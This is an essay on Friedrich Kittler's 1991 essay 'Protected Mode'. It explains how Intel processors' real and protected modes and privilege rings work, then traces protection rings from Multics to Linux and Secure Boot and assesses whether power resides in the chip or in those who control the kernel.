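# Friedrich Kittler's "Protected Mode" and the politics of operating systems

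## Kittler, the personal computer and how protected mode works

"Protected Mode" is a 1991 essay by the German literary scholar and media theorist Friedrich Kittler about a feature of the Intel processors in most personal computers of the time. From the 80286 onward, these chips could run in protected mode, in which the processor itself keeps ordinary programs away from the operating system, the software that runs other programs and shares out the computer's memory, processor time and devices. Engineers generally regard this as a safeguard against faulty or hostile programs. According to a review in the Dutch magazine Mediamatic of a collection containing the essay, Kittler saw it as an exercise of power over the user and located that power in the chip. How far he was right depends partly on what the hardware does, which Intel's manuals describe in detail.

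### Kittler and his machines

Kittler (1943–2011) grew up in Rochlitz, in what became East Germany, until his family moved to the West in 1958. He trained as a literary scholar at Freiburg, where his second thesis, *Aufschreibesysteme 1800/1900* (*Discourse Networks*), was so contentious that the university needed eleven reports before accepting it in 1984. Heilmann and Schröter, in *Friedrich A. Kittler* (2024), write that throughout his work of these years he held that what people say depends less on them than on the systems that get them to speak. These systems included the mother tongue, schooling, state bureaucracies, the army and technical media such as radio and film. "Media determine our situation", he wrote in 1986. He held a chair in German literature at Bochum from 1987 and one in the aesthetics and history of media at the Humboldt University in Berlin from 1993.

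Kittler came to the personal computer late, although he had already soldered together a synthesizer and a digital pitch-shifter and had ended up using Intel processor chips. In 2008 he recalled that his Bochum students had "forced" his first PC on him, a machine with Intel's 80386 processor (the "386"). His digital estate, more than 1.5 million files in the German Literature Archive in Marbach, is consistent with this account. Searches of it have found no file of his from before 1989, the year he switched from a typewriter to a word processor.

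On 11 May 1989 Kittler created a text file named "Kritik", in which he began to keep a journal of his computer's faults. He recorded a "fatal error" at ten in the evening on 11 August, while compiling a program in the language C, and in 1990 he wrote of "bereavements" and "lies". A 486 replaced the 386 on 26 March 1991, and around that time he renamed the journal "maschine". He kept it under various names until August 2011, two months before he died. By the summer of 1990 he also seems to have been trying out assembly language, a notation whose commands correspond closely to the processor's own instructions. That August he wrote a short note on "an ideal operating system", but he took the project no further. When "Protected Mode" appeared, he had been struggling with a PC for about two years.

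### Where the essay appeared

The essay came out in Bonn in *Computer, Macht und Gegenwehr* ("Computers, Power and Resistance"), a volume by computer scientists who wanted, in the words of its subtitle, "a different computer science". Ute Bernhardt and Ingo Ruhmann edited it. Kittler gives these details in a footnote to *There is No Software*, a companion essay in which he argues that software does not exist independently of the machine. In 1993 the publisher Reclam reprinted both texts in *Draculas Vermächtnis* ("Dracula's Legacy"), alongside essays on Bram Stoker, the poet Gottfried Benn and Pink Floyd. The essay had first addressed dissident programmers, but the reprint brought it to readers of literary theory, who have since done most of the arguing about it.

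An English translation of "Protected Mode" is in *The Truth of the Technological World*, which Stanford University Press published in 2014. The French edition of June 2015, *Mode protégé*, again pairs the essay with "There Is No Software" and adds a postface by the media theorist Jussi Parikka. Its publisher and some other accounts date the German originals to 1993, the year of the Reclam collection, but Kittler's footnote gives 1991, with page numbers.

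### Real mode: addresses without checks

A processor finds data in memory by number. Every byte has an address, and to read or write the byte the processor needs that address. Intel's 8086, the ancestor of the chips Kittler used, worked with numbers of 16 bits, which can count only 65,536 bytes. To reach further, the 8086 builds each address out of two such numbers, a segment and an offset. It multiplies the segment by 16 and adds the offset:

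physical address = segment × 16 + offset

Programmers write the pair in hexadecimal, that is, in base 16, where multiplying by 16 just means putting a zero on the end. The pair 1234:0010 therefore gives 12340 + 0010 = 12350. Addresses formed this way have 20 bits and cover 2²⁰ bytes, or one megabyte. (The very highest pairs overshoot the megabyte by almost 64 kilobytes. The 8086 drops the surplus digit and wraps around to the bottom of memory, whereas the 386, according to *Physical Address Formation*, a section of its manual, keeps the digit and can use the extra space.)

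Later Intel processors kept this scheme for older programs under the name real address mode, or real mode. According to Intel's *80286 and 80287 Programmers Reference Manual* (1987), the processor makes no limit or access checks in this mode, and a program may read, write or execute any segment. Segments also overlap, so 1235:0000 and 1234:0010 both lead to the byte at 12350. By choosing a suitable segment, a program can reach any byte in the megabyte, including those that hold another program or the operating system. It can also send commands directly to the disk or the keyboard.

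In real mode, addresses 0 to 1023 hold the interrupt vector table, which has 256 entries of four bytes each. When a device signals the processor, or a program makes an error such as dividing by zero, the processor pauses the current program, looks up the matching entry and jumps to the routine at the address stored there. The table is unprotected, so any program can write a new address into it and control what the computer does at each keystroke.

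### Protected mode: descriptors and ranks

Protected mode keeps the two-part address, but the segment number, now called a selector, no longer gives a memory location. Thirteen of its 16 bits are an index into a descriptor table, a list of segments that the operating system keeps in memory. One bit selects either the global table for the whole system or a local table for the current task. The last two bits hold a privilege level.

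In protected mode, the processor interprets the same pair differently. The selector 1234 refers to entry 582 of the local table, with a stated privilege level of 0. The processor fetches that entry, reads the segment's starting address from it, and adds the offset 0010. The byte's location depends entirely on what the operating system has written in entry 582. It could be anywhere in the 16 megabytes that the 80286 can address, and the program cannot tell where. According to the 80286 manual, programs in this mode have "no access whatsoever" to physical addresses.

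Each entry, or descriptor, records where the segment begins, how long it is, its type (code or data, read-only or writable) and its privilege level. The length and type help prevent many accidents, because a program triggers an error if it runs past the end of its own data or tries to write into a code segment. The privilege level instead ranks one piece of software against another.

The four privilege levels run from level 0, which has the most rights, to level 3, which has the fewest. *Segment-Level Protection*, a section of Intel's 80386 manual, shows them as concentric rings with the most critical software in the centre, "usually the kernel of the operating system". The kernel is the core of the system and runs with full control of the hardware. Ordinary programs belong in the outermost ring. A system need not use all four levels, and the manual recommends levels 0 and 3 for one that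 needs only two. Code can access data at its own level or at a less privileged one, so code at level 0 can access all data, while code at level 3 can access only data at level 3.

Suppose a word processor runs at level 3 and, through a bug or by design, is about to overwrite the kernel's list of running programs. The kernel keeps that list in a level 0 data segment, which is entry 1 in the global table and has the selector 0008.

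1. The program loads 0008 into one of the processor's segment registers, as it must before it can write to the segment.
2. The processor fetches entry 1 and compares three numbers: the level of the running code (3), the level stated in the selector (0) and the level of the segment (0).
3. To pass, the segment's level has to be at least as high a number as the larger of the other two. The larger of 3 and 0 is 3, and 0 falls short of it.
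4. The processor abandons the instruction and raises a "general protection exception". As *Exception Conditions*, from the same manual, explains, it saves the address of the offending instruction, adds an error code that identifies the segment, and passes control to a handler.
5. The handler is a routine of the operating system, which now decides what to do. Usually it shuts the program down.

The attempt fails when the program loads the selector, so the next instruction, which would have done the writing, never runs. The third step also prevents the program from gaining access by requesting more privilege than it has. The program can put any privilege level in the selector, and here it has put the highest, but the processor uses whichever is less privileged, that level or the program's current one.

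Other ways around the barrier are closed too. The program cannot rewrite the descriptor table, because the kernel keeps it in memory that level 3 cannot reach. Nor can it point the processor to a forged table, because the instruction for that works only at level 0. The other instructions that affect the system's control structures are also restricted to level 0, while separate rules govern the instructions that drive devices. The program also cannot jump directly into the kernel's code, because its privilege level is too low.

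Programs still need the kernel's services, for instance to read a file. The kernel can therefore set up call gates, special descriptors that each lead to one fixed starting point in more privileged code. A level-3 program can call such a gate to have the kernel's routine run on its behalf at level 0, but it cannot choose where in the routine to begin. The processor switches to a separate stack (the scratch memory for calls) while the routine runs, so that the routine does not depend on space its caller has provided.

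A descriptor has no field for an owner or a user. The processor ranks segments of code and data but has no information about the person at the keyboard. A program that someone writes and runs on their own PC gets level 3 or level 0 depending on where the operating system has put it.

### Starting up, and the case of MS-DOS

None of this is in force when the computer is switched on. After a reset the processor is in real mode, and *Processor State After Reset*, in the 386 manual, labels the relevant bit of the control register "protection not enabled". An 80286 fetches its first instruction from address FFFF0, sixteen bytes below the top of the megabyte. In a PC, that address is on a chip that permanently stores the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program that starts the devices and loads the first piece of the operating system from disk. Kittler observed in "There Is No Software" that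 no computer could ever start without some elementary functions that the makers have burned into silicon.

The software decides what happens next. *Entering and Leaving Real-Address Mode* notes that even if a system is going to use protected mode, its start-up program runs in real mode for a while to prepare the change. The program first has to write the descriptor tables, which include the rank of every segment. It then sets the protection-enable bit, which puts the processor in protected mode. The code that set the bit continues at level 0 and can start other programs at level 3. Those programs cannot clear the bit, because the instruction for doing so is reserved for level 0. The chip provides the four ranks and enforces them, but the first software to take control after a reset assigns them.

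MS-DOS, the Microsoft operating system that came with most PCs of the period, ran in real mode and did not use protected mode. It had no more privilege than the programs it started, and any of them could overwrite it. To a programmer, a 386 under plain MS-DOS behaved like a very fast 8086 with some additional instructions and registers. Its protective circuits did nothing unless other software, such as a memory manager or a later version of Windows, switched them on. Kittler used MS-DOS daily, and it left the hierarchy he wrote about switched off in his own PC. In "There Is No Software" he calls himself "a subject of Microsoft DOS" and apologises to users of Windows and UNIX for confining himself to "this most stupid of operating systems".

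## Kittler's case that the chip itself exercises power

This account of "Protected Mode" relies on published descriptions and quotations of the essay, and on its companion essay, "There Is No Software". Kittler thought that the computer industry was hiding the machine from its users under layers of software, and that with protected mode the processor itself had begun to restrict their access. MS-DOS left protected mode switched off in his own PC, but he treated it as the last stage of a longer development, which "There Is No Software" traces from the screen downwards.

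### From WordPerfect to voltages

Kittler's example is the word processor WordPerfect on an IBM AT, a PC built around the 80286. To start it, the user types WP and presses Enter. The printed manual describes the program as if it controlled the machine and could change the screen or claim memory at will. Kittler points out that the program does none of this on its own. DOS reads the name from the keyboard, finds the file, converts relative addresses in it to absolute ones, copies it from disk into memory and only then hands the processor over to "a slave named WordPerfect". DOS is in turn an extension of the BIOS, the start-up program stored permanently on a chip, which, like all code, ultimately consists of differences in voltage.

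Each layer also hides the one below it. A programming handbook that Kittler quotes defines BIOS services by their ability to "hide the details of controlling the underlying hardware" from the programmer's own code. By the same logic, DOS hides the BIOS, and WordPerfect hides DOS. In his view, two recent changes completed this "system of secrecy". Graphical interfaces replaced typed commands with pictures that hid the entire machine, and hardware protection blocked access to the kernel, so users could no longer see or reach the lower layers.

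Kittler defends the bolder claim in the essay's title by responding to the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1937 Turing described an imaginary computer with an endless paper tape and no limit on time. A universal machine of this kind can imitate any other, so in theory a program is the same on every machine. Kittler answers that real machines have finite memory and speed, and that these limits affect the code. DOS cannot read file names longer than eight letters, so WordPerfect, which has eleven, needs a shorter one. He adds that programmability is itself a property of hardware. A computer consists of simple switches that combine in many ways, so it can simulate a combination lock, but nobody can reprogram the lock to do another job.

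These points show that a program needs a machine and is shaped by its limits, but they don't show that there is no software. The same WordPerfect disk worked in many PCs, so the running copies had something in common other than a particular set of electrical charges. Kittler cites a 1985 decision in which Germany's high court treated programs as material things, but the phrase he quotes from it, "embodiments of intellectual achievement" in English, still allows for something that is embodied. He also qualifies the title, writing that there would be no software if computers were not surrounded by everyday language and money ("books and bucks"). On this version, software does exist, as a product with a name, a price and a licence.

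Kittler's political argument requires only the weaker claim that a program can act solely through the layers beneath it. If so, a restriction at the bottom applies to everything above it, regardless of the promises in the manual.

### The comparison with one-way functions

Kittler uses cryptography to explain how the layers conceal the machine. He writes that the growing hierarchy of programming languages works "exactly the same way" as a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but too slow to reverse in practice. He makes this comparison in both essays.

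Multiplication is the usual example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. In Kittler's definition, the work grows polynomially with the size of the problem in the easy direction and exponentially in the other. If the forward calculation takes n² steps and the reverse takes 2ⁿ, then for n = 100 the forward calculation takes 10,000 steps and the reverse about 10³⁰. A faster computer hardly helps, because adding one to n doubles the work of the reverse calculation.

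Compiling a program works differently. A compiler translates source code in a language such as C into the processor's own instructions. The file the customer buys contains all of these instructions, because the processor has to read them. A disassembler, which turns them back into assembly language, takes time roughly proportional to the length of the file. Someone then has to work out what the assembly code does, which can be very slow because the programmer's comments and most of the names are gone. No amount of computing can restore them, since many different source texts compile to the same instructions. But a patient reader can work out the method and write new source code that does the same job.

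Kittler's comparison of compiled software to one-way functions fails on the point he uses it to make. He says that one-way functions "hide an algorithm from its result", but in cryptography the algorithm is normally public and the input is secret. Customers of compiled software also receive the algorithm, though in a form that is tedious to read.

Kittler's own programming habits support this. He wrote mathematical routines in assembly language, including a 56-line routine for the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and he loved to step through running programs in a debugger. A C compiler would have produced longer and clumsier code for the same formula, but the difference would have been in the labour involved.

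His commercial evidence does not support the stronger reading either. He writes that every licence, trademark and dongle (a plug that a program needs in order to run) proves that the one-way function works. But a dongle guards against copying, which doesn't require understanding the code, and a licence that forbids customers to decompile a program would be pointless if decompiling were impossible. These measures suggest that manufacturers did not trust compilation to protect their programs.

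A better comparison appears a few lines later in Kittler's essay, where he quotes the IBM researcher Charles Bennett on "logical depth", a measure of the work behind a message that its receiver doesn't have to repeat. The receiver "could in principle have figured out" the content, but only with considerable money, time or computation. Compiled software fits this description well. If we read Kittler's argument as one about the resources needed to understand a program, it keeps most of its political force, because those resources largely determine who looks inside. A rival company may pay an engineer to study a program for months, but someone who just wants to write letters will not.

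### Shut out of one's own machine

Protected mode, by contrast, cannot be overcome with patience. A level-3 program cannot access a kernel segment, however many times it tries. The comparison with one-way functions concerns what users can find out, but the processor's check limits what their programs may do, even if the users have found out everything.

Kittler writes that the barrier keeps "untrusted programs" and "untrusted users" from any access to the kernel and the input/output channels, which are the routes to devices such as the disk and the keyboard. The second phrase is not strictly accurate, because the chip holds no information about users, but people can act on a computer only through programs. Suppose the owner of a PC writes a program to control the sound hardware directly, and the operating system runs it at level 3 and reserves the hardware for itself. The processor then blocks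 the owner's program just as it would block a stranger's, however skilled the owner is. I take this to be the strongest form of the complaint about access.

According to Mediamatic, Kittler tied the complaint to a story of decline, in which computers made no distinction between instructions and data until user-friendliness arrived. The reviewer compares the story to original sin and the exile from paradise, but it has a technical basis. In real mode, a program can write numbers into memory as data and then run them as instructions, and it can rewrite its own code while running. Protected mode enforces a division between code and data segments, which is a loss for someone who thinks of programming as a kind of writing that can also read and alter itself.

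In "Protected Mode" Kittler looks back fondly on "good old times" when "even literary critics" could do as they pleased with a 386. He meant changing the contents of registers so that the processor would work with a synthesizer module, which required direct control of the hardware. He was describing the recent past, since he replaced his own 386 only in March 1991, the year the essay came out.

The 386 is an awkward example for Kittler, though, because it already had the protected mode he feared. Literary critics could do as they liked with the chip only because the software they ran left the protection off. His memory of that lost freedom therefore supports a warning about what operating systems would do with such chips better than it supports a charge against the chip alone.

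### Foucault and the circuit

Kittler looked for power in the chip partly because of the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. Foucault argued that power works through practical arrangements as well as through a ruler's prohibitions. A school timetable, a medical file or the layout of a prison shapes what people do and what others can know about them. These arrangements can keep working without anyone giving orders. Studying them means examining the details of the building or the form more closely than the intentions of whoever is in charge.

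Foucault asked which rules of discourse make it possible to say some things in a given period and impossible to say others. Frédérique Vargoz, who later translated both essays into French, explains in MCD's *Friedrich Kittler* (2012) that Kittler extended this question from language to the whole technical environment. If typewriters and gramophones help determine what people can say, then so do processors, and a list of permitted and forbidden memory accesses can properly be analysed in the same way. The *Mediamatic* review argues that a Foucauldian study of the present should therefore look for power in the chip and not stop at the surface.

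Kittler had already moved toward this argument in "No Such Agency", a 1986 newspaper article about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In the translation that Feigelfeld and Parikka introduce in *Kittler on the NSA*, he calls circuits "their own bureaucracy", made of data, addresses and commands, and doubts that they could also obey a bureaucracy that works in ordinary language. He writes that the limits of automatic data processing "aren't laws, but technologies".

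Protected mode illustrates the difference. A law against reading other people's files sets a penalty but leaves the act possible, whereas the processor stops the offending instruction before it takes effect, with no possibility of appeal. Anyone who studied only the laws and contracts around the PC would miss a rule that the machine applies every time a program loads a segment.

Foucault's approach also applies to the system's ease of use. Vargoz writes that the industry restricts access to the machine while channeling the wish for access into quick, easy interfaces. People who never want to reach the kernel will not notice that they cannot. Kittler could therefore speak of power without showing that any engineer at Intel meant to dominate anyone.

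But an analysis in Foucault's manner would not single out the chip. It would cover the processor together with the operating system that fills its tables, the manuals, the licences and the training of programmers. The chip belongs in that list, and Kittler believed that media theorists of the time had mostly left it out. Showing that the chip *itself* is the seat of power takes a further argument, which the priority of hardware in "There Is No Software" is presumably meant to supply. That priority shows that nothing can happen without the chip, but not that the chip determines what happens, just as a prison's walls don't determine who is locked up in it.

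### Military secrets and the "crypto-industrial complex"

Kittler also used a military model to explain protected mode. According to *Mediamatic*, he saw the division between real and protected mode as a return to an old practice of releasing part of a technology while military researchers keep its core secret. He believed this pattern ran through the whole twentieth century.

"No Such Agency" gives two examples of what he meant. Kittler writes that the German army let civilians have radio in 1923 only after it was clear that a Berlin company, the maker of the Enigma, would be able to mechanise the encryption of army messages. The public could then listen to broadcasts while the army's traffic stayed unreadable. The second example is Lucifer, a cipher that IBM developed for sale. By Kittler's account, the NSA had IBM cut 72 bits from the cipher before it reached the market. If these were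 bits of the key, the cut divided the number of keys an eavesdropper must try by 2⁷², or more than a thousand billion billion. The cipher still worked for customers, but the state kept a better chance of reading what they wrote. Kittler adapted a Rolling Stones song to express the principle, writing that we can always get what we want, but not what we need, which is "information on information".

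Intel's processor fits the pattern only in part. In "There Is No Software", Kittler attributes the two changes that completed the concealment to "computer design (or DoD politics)", meaning the US Department of Defense. He offers no evidence there for the words in brackets, only a footnote to "Protected Mode". Intel also published the rules of protected mode in its manuals. The *Mediamatic* review does mention a handbook stating that certain encodings "are not provided". An encoding is the pattern of bits by which a processor recognises an instruction, and leaving one out of the manual does withhold part of the technology. But that omission is separate from the privilege levels, which keep programs out of the kernel without hiding information from readers.

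The media theorist Jussi Parikka has made this military side central to his reading of Kittler. His postface to the French edition presents Kittler as a theorist of the "crypto-industrial complex", a phrase Kittler uses in "No Such Agency" and credits to the journalist James Bamford, whose book on the NSA he was discussing. The phrase means the NSA and the companies around it, such as IBM, Cray Research and Bell Labs. These companies exchanged leading technicians with the agency and, Kittler says, built satellites and computers five years ahead of their time so that the agency could listen in.

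Abline (2016) reviews the French edition in *Friedrich Kittler, Mode protégé*, which gives some idea of how Parikka applies this to the two essays. Abline describes software in Kittler's analysis as a place of concealment, and the essays as an early attempt to dismantle the hold that technology companies and spy agencies have through computer systems. He quotes the postface on the "mechanisms of power/knowledge" that define everyday reality, which is Foucault's vocabulary again. He says the postface also credits Kittler with detecting the workings of the intelligence services thirty years before they became public, presumably a reference to the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

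That last claim deserves somewhat less weight, because Kittler learned much of what he wrote about the NSA from Bamford's book, which anyone could buy. Feigelfeld and Parikka are more careful in their introduction to the English translation. They say the article is less a reason to call him a visionary than a reminder of the agency's long technological history. They suggest that for Kittler "secrecy is power", and stress that he was always as interested in institutions as in their technical networks.

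This changes where one would look for the power in a PC. In the Lucifer case, an agency wanted a weaker cipher, a company supplied it, and the shortened key worked as they had arranged. If protected mode belongs in the same series, the chip is the means by which some organisation shuts users out, and one would have to name that organisation. On the *Mediamatic* account, one would look for power in the chip itself and would not have to name an organisation.

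## The case for protection, and the question of who controls the top level

Engineers had worked out most of what became protected mode before personal computers existed. They were building time-sharing systems, large machines that many people used at once from separate terminals. They worried that if any program could access all of memory, one user's bug could destroy another's work, and a hostile program could read anyone's data.

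Kittler knew this justification and distrusted it. In a passage from "Protected Mode" that Niebisch quotes in *Close Writing. Friedrich Kittler und die Digital Humanities* (2015), he lists data protection, the user interface and user-friendliness as slogans under which the industry has "condemned" people to remain human. His alternative was Turing's "paper machine", a person who works through a program with pencil and paper as a computer would. Whether data protection was only a slogan depends on what the engineers were trying to do and whether their reasons still hold on a computer with one user.

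### Walls between users

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) starts with a simple machine. Two numbers in a special register, a base and a bound, mark out the part of memory that the running program may use. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, a request for address 45,000 goes through and a request for address 52,000 fails. The hardware checks every memory reference the program makes.

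The wall fails if a program can load its own numbers into the register. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore add a privileged state bit to the processor, and only a program running with that bit on can change the register. The supervisor, which later engineers called the kernel, runs with the bit on. Any other program can turn it on only by handing control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point, much as with Intel's call gates. Separating users thus requires some code that can change the register and that users cannot tamper with. On this account, the top level exists because people of equal standing need to be kept apart.

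Schroeder and Saltzer had already described a more elaborate design in 1972, in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*. The paper was about Multics, a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their design replaced the single bit with eight concentric rings, numbered from 0 at the centre to 7. It already contained much of Intel's later scheme, including descriptors, gates, separate stacks and instructions that work only in ring 0.

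The Multics design also guarded against a subtler danger. Suppose a user's program calls the supervisor to copy data to an address inside the supervisor's own memory. The supervisor is allowed to write there, so it could damage itself. In Multics, the address therefore carries the caller's ring number, and the processor checks the access against the caller's ring or the supervisor's, whichever is less privileged. Intel's chips later did the same with the privilege level in a selector.

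The supervisor occupied only rings 0 and 1, and ordinary programs ran in ring 4. Users could build their own protected systems in rings 2 and 3 without having them vetted first. A user with a sensitive database could put a program there that let colleagues consult the data and logged each request. Users could also run an untested program, or one borrowed from somebody they didn't trust, in ring 5, where it could not damage their other files. A teacher could run students' programs in ring 6 and grade them with a program in ring 4.

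Multics users could therefore set up their own protection boundaries as well as work within the supervisor's. Windows and Linux use only levels 0 and 3 of Intel's four privilege levels, so PC users have no counterpart to the rings that Multics set aside for its users' own protected systems.

### From shared machines to private ones

This history rules out one version of Kittler's claim, that protection rings were invented to subordinate PC users. Schroeder and Saltzer published the design ten years before the 80286 came out and several years before there was a PC market.

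Kittler's aside about "DoD politics" has some support. The US Department of Defense, through its Advanced Research Projects Agency, sponsored the MIT programme behind the ring design. Saltzer and Schroeder also cite the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example of *least privilege*, the principle that every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. But they wrote about airline reservations and warehouse records as well as defence, and they published everything. They also made openness a design principle, arguing that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it and that any sceptical user should be able to check that it is adequate.

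The secrecy Kittler objected to has a separate history from hardware protection. In the 1950s, computer makers delivered programs with their source code so that customers could adapt them, as Schrape recounts in *Open-Source-Projekte als Utopie, Methode und Innovationsstrategie* (2016). IBM helped found SHARE, a society in which customers exchanged improvements. Restrictive licences spread from the mid-1960s, when firms began to sell software separately, and IBM announced separate offers for hardware and software after an antitrust case that began in 1969. Firms stopped sharing source code because software had become something they could sell. Kittler's "system of secrecy" joins this commercial development to hardware protection, but either can exist without the other, as with MS-DOS, which was a closed product without hardware protection.

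A better objection on Kittler's behalf is that the owner of a private computer may not need protection designed for shared machines. Saltzer and Schroeder call "multiple use" their key concern, and they remark that, as far as protection and sharing are concerned, someone on a system that completely isolates its users might as well have a private computer.

The engineers' answer is that even a PC with one user runs programs written by many strangers, any of which may be faulty or hostile. Multics offered ring 5 for this situation. This is a good answer, and the internet has made it much stronger than it was in 1991. It justifies isolating programs from one another, but it doesn't settle who should control that isolation. Multics users were guests on an institution's machine, whereas PC owners have bought the whole machine and their own programs may still have only a guest's privileges on it.

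Saltzer and Schroeder's definitions also allow for protection against the computer's owner. They use "unauthorized" to mean contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, and their list of violations includes the unauthorized use of a proprietary program. On a PC, the vendor may be the one who controls a program in this sense, and the intruder may be the customer who bought the computer.

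Rings also protect in only one direction. Users have no defence against the supervisor, which can read their data, so they have to trust the people who wrote its code. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledge this limit, describing rings as a restricted form of a more general scheme in which no program need outrank another. They say that making the general scheme cheap and simple was still a difficult research problem, so the strict hierarchy was partly a compromise over cost.

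### Linux and the vacant top level

The chip's design doesn't determine who those people are, because level 0 goes to whatever software takes control first after a reset. A student showed what this could mean the same year Kittler's essay came out.

Around April 1991 Linus Torvalds, at the University of Helsinki, began to experiment with the 386's circuits for switching between tasks. He recalls in *Linux's History* (1992), a collection of his early messages with comments, that he had no plan to write a kernel. Getting the chip into protected mode was the worst part. After an error the 386 simply restarted, which cleared the screen and any clue to the mistake, and no debugger he knew of could follow the processor through the change. So he put endless loops at strategic places, knowing that the machine would freeze if it reached the loop and restart if the error came earlier. It took him about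 two months to get the basic mechanisms working. In one early result, two processes printed the letters A and B respectively, with a timer switching between them.

He was working under Minix, a small Unix-like system, and met the same barrier Kittler complained of, because Minix gave his programs no access to device registers or interrupts. MS-DOS would have let him reach the devices, but without the 386's 32-bit mode. He could test device drivers only by restarting the machine with his own code in place of Minix. His kernel then ran at level 0, and Minix remained only as data on the disk.

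Torvalds announced the project on 25 August 1991 in *What would you like to see most in minix?*, calling it "just a hobby". When a reader asked about moving it to another computer, he replied the next day that this was impossible, since the system used "every conceivable feature of the 386" he could find (Torvalds, 1991). He was writing it partly to teach himself the chip. He used the chip's segments to keep programs apart, giving each one 64 megabytes. The maximum of 64 programs therefore filled the four gigabytes the 386 can address (64 × 64 = 4,096 megabytes).

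Torvalds released the kernel's full source code, and early versions started with the user logged in as *root*, the administrator's account, which can do almost anything on a Unix system. Root's programs still run at level 3, but a person with root access and the source code can rewrite the kernel and restart the machine with the new version.

Kittler's first PC had contained the same model of chip. With the same levels and checks, the chip could enforce a company's rules or those of a student who had published his code. This is strong evidence against the view that the chip alone holds the power. The hardware does, however, give such a machine one commanding position, and everyone else depends on whoever occupies it. Linux kept this hierarchy but changed who occupied that position.

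### Kittler's turn to free software

Kittler had also wanted a different system in control of the top level. His note on an ideal operating system came several months before Torvalds started Linux. Later, in a programming manual that Niebisch quotes, he wrote that the part on DOS ought to shrink and the part on Unix ought to grow. He cited John 3:30, where John the Baptist says that Jesus must increase and he himself must decrease. By 2000 Kittler had moved his journal of computer faults to Linux, and that October he gave a lecture in Hamburg titled "Versenkte Hardware, freie Software" ("Sunken Hardware, Free Software").

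Kittler's fullest tribute comes in *Science (Scholarship) as Open Source Process*, a piece about universities. It praises programmers at MIT who "resisted venality" and a student in Helsinki, Linus Torvalds, who overcame "the widespread fear of assemblers and cold starts". Kittler had written about the fear of assemblers before. Niebisch notes that "Protected Mode" quotes trade magazines that said programming in machine language would drive people mad. A cold start is when the computer comes on and no operating system is yet in control. Kittler was praising Torvalds for using this opening, which Kittler's own argument about the chip had neglected.

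This completes Kittler's 1991 complaint against the industry rather than revising it. He had accused companies of keeping people away from the machine, and now he could point to a system that gave them access. Consistent with this, Niebisch reads the earlier essays as a refusal to submit to the power structures behind computer and software firms. In a 1997 essay, Kittler warned against leaving knowledge to such firms and recalled that Unix, though it came from Bell Labs, had developed in the universities.

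Linux, unlike MS-DOS, runs in protected mode. If the division between privilege levels were itself the exercise of power, Kittler would have had to see his move from DOS to Linux as submitting to that power. He welcomed the move, which makes sense only if what mattered was who wrote the kernel and whether others could read and change it. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn his earlier claim about the chip, but his later position no longer depends on it.

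Free software has not kept companies away from the top level either. Kittler wrote, "Look how much 'edu' is in the sources of the Linux kernel", referring to the internet addresses of American universities. But by 2015, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Schrape, paid programmers were doing more than 80 per cent of the work on the kernel. Some of them worked for Google, IBM and Intel, so Intel makes the chip and also helps to write the code that governs it. The kernel's licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to do so on the same terms, which prevents these firms from closing the code but still lets them decide which improvements to pay for.

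### Who may start the machine, and who may stay in the kernel

Torvalds could replace Minix with his own system because his PC would start any code he gave it. Most newer PCs have Secure Boot, which makes the start-up program check a digital signature on the operating system's first piece of code before running it. PC makers generally install certificates from Microsoft for this check, and many Linux distributors ask Microsoft to sign a small loader that starts their system.

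Engineers have a serious reason to restrict what runs before the operating system, because a hostile program that runs there can take level 0, and no later check will remove it. But Secure Boot also comes close to what Kittler feared, since a rule in the machine now affects who can control the top level, and one company holds the most widely accepted key. This dependence became visible when Microsoft's original certificates, issued in 2011, began to expire in June 2026. PCs without the replacements can still start, but they miss later security fixes for the start-up software, and Linux distributors have had to plan around Microsoft's timetable. On most ordinary PCs, owners can switch Secure Boot off or install other keys. As long as that remains possible, owners who know about the setting have final control.

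A second dispute concerns programs that already run in the kernel. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for a product that runs partly in the Windows kernel, and millions of computers crashed. Because the error occurred at level 0, it could crash the whole system, whereas at level 3 it would normally have ended only one program. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of failure in mind when they argued that least privilege limits the damage from accidents. Microsoft has since worked with security companies on ways to run their products outside the kernel.

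The engineering case for this change is hard to fault. The politics are less comfortable, because Microsoft sells security software and also sets the terms on which its competitors can access the kernel. Kittler would have recognised the arrangement, though here a company plainly makes the decision and the processor applies it.

### Machines elsewhere

All of this assumes that the computer is within its user's reach. In *There is no Software, there are just Services*, Kaldrack and Leeker (2015) argue that this is ceasing to be true. People used to buy a program and install it on a PC. Now they rent access to one, and much of the work takes place in distant data centres, which they reach through the device on their desk. Kaldrack and Leeker call their own slogan "inadmissibly simplified", since companies still sell software, and services have accompanied computers from the start. They also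 use it against Kittler, arguing that if hardware has always come with support, documentation, engineers and contracts, then politics and economics determine the situation more than circuits do.

Their contributors describe what users lose. Andrew Lison observes that Adobe's subscription model makes it practically impossible to crack programs such as Photoshop. Seth Erickson and Christopher Kelty point out that an app may be the only way to reach one's own files in the cloud. Jussi Parikka writes that there are no services, "just vouchers" for access to them.

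The remedies that worked on the 386 don't help much here. Users can boot any kernel they like on their own laptops, but not on the data centre's servers. Those servers may well run Linux, since, as Schrape notes, Linux-based systems dominate the server market. Users are then free to read and change the source code, but someone else decides which version runs at level 0. They are again in the position of Multics users, who shared a large machine owned by someone else and needed protection from the strangers using it.

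## Does knowing the hardware mean understanding and governing the machine?

Torvalds could take over the top privilege level of his PC because he had learned how the 386 worked. Kittler wanted far more people to learn such things. He blamed the humanities for what he called "computer illiteracy", and from 1992 he tried to remedy it in his own classes.

### Kittler's programming classes

That summer, while still in Bochum, Kittler announced a weekly colloquium called "Literature and Computer Sciences I". In Berlin he spent two of his eight weekly teaching hours on computing until he retired in 2008. A 1994 course on graphics began as a crash course in C and the basic design of computers, and later classes moved on to assembly language. Students brought whatever they were working on, such as a program for solving mazes. Kittler had meant to reach all his students, but the classes soon shrank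 to a small group with hardly any women.

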